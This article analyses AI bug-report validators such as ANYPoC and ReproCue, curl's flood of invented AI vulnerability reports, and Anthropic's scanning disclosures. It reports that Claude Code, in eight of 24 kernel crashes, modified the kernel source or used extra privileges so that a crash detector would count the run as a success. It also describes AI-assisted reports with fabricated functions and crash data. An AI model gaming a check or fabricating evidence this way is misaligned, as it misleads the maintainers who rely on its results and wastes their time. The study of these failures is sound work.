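With 121 real reports and 2,579 false ones, even a modest f produces far more invalid PoCs than there are bugs to find. The rates below come from the half of the test that people wrote, because the model-written half favored ANYPoC. On the human-written reports, plain Claude Code produced valid PoCs for 17 of 48 real bugs and invalid ones for 29, and it failed to reject 45 of 48 false reports. Applied to the 2,700 reports, these rates give

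- 121 × 17/48 ≈ 43 valid PoCs,
- 121 × 29/48 ≈ 73 invalid PoCs for real bugs, and
- 2,579 × 45/48 ≈ 2,418 PoCs for bugs that do not exist.

Only 43 of the 2,534 PoCs, or about 2 percent, would be valid. The table gives the same calculation for all four systems, and its last column shows the result if half of the reports were real.

| Validator | Valid PoCs | Invalid PoCs, real bug | PoCs for false reports | Share valid | Share valid if half the reports are real |
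|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 43 | 73 | 2,418 | 2% | 19% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 61 | 43 | 2,149 | 3% | 30% |
| ANYPoC with Claude Code | 61 | 13 | 430 | 12% | 65% |
| ANYPoC with Codex | 66 | 3 | 54 | 54% | 93% |

If checking each PoC took an hour, a developer would need more than a year of full-time work to check Claude Code's output and about three weeks to check the output of ANYPoC with Codex. ANYPoC with Claude Code does reasonably well in the balanced test, but on the 2,700 reports, about seven of every eight PoCs it sent to the developer would be invalid.

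These figures are rough because the 121 includes only the bugs that the search found, and ANYPoC had presumably rejected other real ones. If the 2,700 reports contained twice as many real bugs, the valid share would rise to 70 percent for ANYPoC with Codex but only to about 3 percent for plain Claude Code. Zhao and colleagues also count duplicates as noise, but a second report of a real bug can lead to a valid PoC, although the developer learns nothing new from it.

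False reports written by people may also differ from those written by a model. With the rates from the model-written half of the test, the valid share would be 23 percent for ANYPoC with Claude Code and 35 percent for ANYPoC with Codex. For both plain agents, it would stay between 2 and 3 percent.

The 54 percent figure is the least certain because it depends on a single accepted false report out of 48. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of accepting false reports runs from 0.05 to 11 percent. If the other rates stay the same, the share of valid PoCs could be from about 19 to 94 percent. Measuring the error rate properly would take several hundred false reports.

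Running a cheaper agent more often gives people more PoCs to inspect. Zhao and colleagues ran plain Claude Code twice on all 192 reports, for nearly the price of one ANYPoC run. The second run raised the number of real bugs with a valid PoC from 43 to 56, but it also added 180 PoCs. Together the two runs produced 366 PoCs, while ANYPoC produced 82 and proved 62 bugs.

### What a lost bug costs

ANYPoC keeps the number of false proofs low partly by giving up more often. It rejected 28 of the 96 real reports with Claude Code and 33 with Codex, while the plain agents rejected 2 and 9. However, plain Claude Code attached an invalid PoC to 51 of the real reports it kept, and plain Codex did so for 40. A patient developer might still find those bugs by ignoring the PoC and reading the report.

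Whether to look through a validator's rejections depends on how many of them are real. Suppose that a rejected report is real with probability p, that checking it takes h hours, and that missing a real bug does as much harm as L hours of wasted work. Checking is worthwhile if

pL > h.

On the 2,700 reports, ANYPoC with Codex would reject about 53 real reports and 2,525 false ones, so about one rejection in 49 would be of a real bug. If rechecking each rejection took an hour, a developer would spend about 49 hours for every bug recovered. In the human-written half of the test, where half of the reports were real, the same system rejected 21 real reports and 47 false ones, so recovering a bug would take a little over three hours. Because so few of the 2,700 reports are real, it is reasonable to discard ANYPoC's rejections in bulk, even though this loses some real bugs, as happened in Mjolnir's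 initial review.

The harm L varies far more than the hour. It is much greater than 49 hours of work for a flaw that lets any website take over a browser, and much less for a misleading error message. A project could therefore check only the rejected reports that claim severe consequences, although models often overstate severity.

L also depends on who else is looking for the bug. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, describes receiving reports of the same flaw several days in a row. If a bug is that easy to find, someone will probably report it again soon, so rejecting one report does little harm. But attackers can use the same tools, and they may exploit a dangerous bug before the next report arrives.

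Developers lose time to a false success, while the program's users bear most of the risk of a false rejection. A maintainer who considers only workload will therefore tend to make the validator too strict.

### Learning how to reproduce kernel bugs

Proving more of the real bugs is a better way out of this trade-off. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues presented ReproCue, which writes PoCs for bugs that AI reviewers report in the Linux kernel. The reviews come from Sashiko, a Google system that checks proposed kernel changes and emails developers written descriptions of the problems it finds.

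ReproCue first learns from old bugs. Its agents tried to reproduce 806, taken from public vulnerability records and from Syzbot, a service that fuzzes the kernel automatically. They succeeded with 317 and recorded every step. A program then sorts the steps into four general types: reading the code, preparing the environment, writing the PoC and running it. Commands that fit none of these, such as mounting a disk image, become steps of their own if they occur in at least two successful runs.

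The program also looks for steps that failed and later succeeded. For each one, it records the earlier step the agents returned to, the error and the change that fixed it. The result for each part of the kernel is a finite-state machine, a map of the steps and the permitted moves between them, with practical advice for each step.

The map for BPF, which runs small checked programs inside the kernel, has extra steps for loading and verifying them. If the kernel's verifier rejects the program, ReproCue returns to writing the PoC. If the kernel lacks a build option, it returns to preparing the environment. One piece of advice is to match the version of pahole, a build tool, to the kernel. An agent might otherwise discover this requirement only after several slow rebuilds.

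For a new review, ReproCue uses one agent to write and run the PoC and another to build the kernel and configure the virtual machine. Each agent receives only the advice for its current step. ReproCue stops when the PoC triggers the reported bug or the budget runs out.

Wu and colleagues tested ReproCue on the 100 most recent reviews in which Sashiko had reported a problem. They compared it with K-Repro, an agent that reproduces kernel bugs, and SyzDirect, a fuzzer that targets a chosen place in the code. K-Repro is not public, so they rebuilt it from its published design. Both agent systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from April 2026. All three systems also tried to reproduce 50 known Syzbot bugs and 50 known vulnerabilities that ReproCue had not learned from. The table shows how many of the crashes matched the reported bug.

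| System | 100 new AI reviews | 50 Syzbot bugs | 50 known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReproCue | 49 of 52 crashes | 34 of 38 (89.5%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| K-Repro | 10 of 13 | 23 of 38 (60.5%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| SyzDirect | 9 of 27 | 18 of 25 (72%) | 11 of 15 (73.3%) |

ReproCue took 73 minutes and cost $0.21 per review on average. On the new reviews it was wrong three times, because it triggered a similar fault elsewhere in the kernel and counted it as the reported one. With another model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, it proved 42 reviews, and its precision on the Syzbot bugs fell to 75.7 percent.

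Both parts of the design seem necessary. Without the learned maps, ReproCue proved 14 reviews instead of 49. With one fixed kernel and virtual machine, it proved 11, which is unsurprising because 61 of the reviews needed something other than the default setup. With a single agent, it caused 42 crashes, but only 20 matched the review. The amount of past experience seems to matter less. The agents had reproduced only 9 of 203 old memory-management bugs, yet ReproCue proved 6 of the 10 new reviews in that area.

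Claude Code, running the same DeepSeek model, caused 24 crashes, and 13 of them matched. In eight of the 24, it had changed the kernel's source code or used privileges that an ordinary program would not have. A crash detector alone would have accepted these eight.

Every bug in the two sets of known bugs was real, so the high precision on those sets does not show how ReproCue handles false reports. Some of the 51 new reviews it could not prove may have been false, and others may have described bugs that need hardware the virtual machine cannot emulate.

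### Whether proofs persuade maintainers

Wu and colleagues sent the 49 matching PoCs to the kernel mailing lists. Maintainers replied to 35 (71.4 percent) and confirmed 34 (69.4 percent). They rejected the other because the PoC reached its crash by brute force and had little practical use. For comparison, the researchers sampled a month of text-only emails from Sashiko. Maintainers had replied to 21.2 percent of those and confirmed 9.3 percent.

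The difference could mean that a PoC persuades maintainers to take a report seriously. It could also result from selection, since a report that yields a PoC is more likely to be real in the first place. A simple calculation limits how much selection could explain. Suppose maintainers would confirm 9.3 of the 100 test reviews on the text alone. Even if all of those were among the 49 that ReproCue proved, the confirmation rate in that group would be

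9.3 / 49 ≈ 19 percent.

Selection could therefore double the rate but not raise it to 69.4 percent. This assumes the 100 test reviews were similar to the month of emails, which Wu and colleagues did not establish.

Selection probably has more influence on what maintainers say once they reply. Of the reports they answered, they confirmed 97 percent of those with PoCs and about 44 percent of Sashiko's. Many of Sashiko's reviews may be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an evaluation of 48 AI review threads in which 16 reviews were incorrect. But if roughly two thirds of such reviews are right, Sashiko's overall confirmation rate of 9.3 percent must mostly reflect unanswered emails.

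The higher reply rate may not be due to the PoC alone, either. The researchers were following up on a review the developers already had, and a second message from a person may get more attention than an automated first one. Syzbot's results also suggest caution, because maintainers replied to only 19.5 percent of its reports, a slightly lower rate than for Sashiko's text, even though the reports contain detailed crash diagnostics.

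Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is observational. An experiment could take reviews that already have a PoC, send half with the PoC and half without it, and compare the replies. Future work could also test how well maintainers recognize a false proof. The researchers checked every crash by hand before writing to anyone, so the maintainers never received the three that did not match.

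### curl's invented reports and their disappearance

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, have described what happens when nobody filters the reports first. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, presented an early example in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk from October. The report named a function that does not exist in curl, and its debugging session, crash and processor register contents were all invented.

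curl had paid for vulnerability reports since April 2019. According to Stenberg, the program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. As invented reports increased, he tried several ways to discourage them, which the Linux news site LWN describes. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, though not enough.

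In January 2026, curl received seven bug bounty submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project ended the program on January 31. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in a passage reprinted in LWN's *Stenberg* that handling the submissions was mentally exhausting and that some took a long time to disprove. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith." These reporters were people using AI, but the bounty gave them the same incentive that training gives a model when it rewards success and does not penalize false claims.

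The invented reports then almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15 to 16 percent of submissions were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI reports became common. The number of reports had doubled from 2025. By October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI and that they often came with good PoCs. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js supported his account in the discussion that Elektroniktidningen covered.

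Ending the payments may have helped, but Stenberg mainly credits better tools, because many other projects saw the same change. Plain agents may still produce false proofs, since maintainers see only what reporters send, and a reporter's software may already have discarded many failed attempts. The ANYPoC comparison measured plain agents before any such filtering, with models from late 2025.

Better reports have not reduced the work. In *26th May 2026*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. In October the rate reached about ten a day for a time, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 24, 2026. curl responded by making low- and medium-severity reports public, so anyone can help assess them. Stenberg estimates that each report takes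 hours to days to assess and that good reports take longer than bad ones. By his count, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, nearly as many as the paid program produced in almost seven years.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

On November 5, 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up. Each came with a PoC. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

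| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch suggested in the last of these would have replaced correct code with code that had the reported vulnerability.

Forty-one of the 45 findings, or 91 percent, identified a real problem, so few were false successes in the narrow sense. But 40 of the 45 were wrong as claims about security. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities." He adds that curl had recently raised its threshold, so it would have accepted more of the findings as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. About 43 percent of other reports in 2026 had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80 percent of these findings.

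A PoC does little to prevent this kind of error, because it can show that the software misbehaves without showing that an attacker gains anything. Stenberg also notes that no user had run into most of these problems. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and he was considering whether curl should stay in the program if the findings remained so trivial.

### The human review behind Anthropic's disclosures

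Anthropic's dashboard covers a much larger set of findings. Six outside security firms do the slow work of reproducing each finding they receive, judging whether it is real and how severe it is, and writing the report for the maintainers. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, up from 1,596 in 281 projects in May. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 had gone through the firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that this group may contain false positives.

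The people who received the reports therefore had to do the final check on nearly two thirds of them. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, over three times as many as had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the difference is duplicates, but Anthropic also says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

The firms' confirmation rate of 94 percent and curl's rate of 11 percent measure different things. The firms count a finding as valid even if someone has already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model. curl's closest equivalent is the 91 percent of findings that identified some real problem. The firms also concentrate on severe findings, while Anthropic had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low severity.

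Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports and patched about one in eight of the reported bugs. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of one another. A PoC would not reveal that a finding is a duplicate, so each duplicate may have had a valid PoC and still taken up a maintainer's time.

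Zhao and colleagues compare their own effort with an earlier stage of this program, in which six firms triaged 1,900 findings, leading to 97 fixes. Three of the researchers handled 2,700 reports with ANYPoC's help. The comparison probably overstates ANYPoC's advantage, because the firms had to assess the severity of each vulnerability and write reports for hundreds of unfamiliar projects, while the researchers worked on 12 projects and also counted bugs with no effect on security.

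Anthropic's bounty rules for its own products require reporters to supply a working PoC and allow the company to close theoretical reports written by AI.

### Tests that Mozilla kept

ANYPoC's search found 32 bugs in Firefox, more than in any other project. Mozilla's developers confirmed all of them, had fixed 23 by the time of publication, and added 16 of the PoCs to Firefox's own tests. According to Zhao and colleagues, the maintainers contacted them to learn more about ANYPoC and praised its "high quality bug reports." For the slow number conversion, the attached timing test let developers see the problem without reading the machine code Firefox had generated.

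This favorable account comes from the people who sent the reports, after they had checked ANYPoC's results themselves. It does not include the time Mozilla's developers spent on each report.

Other projects responded differently to PoCs from the same system. LLVM's developers had confirmed only 4 of 11 bugs, and the other 7 were still pending. In two further cases, developers replied that the program was behaving as intended. The PoCs had shown the software's behavior accurately, and the developers corrected the documentation instead of the code.
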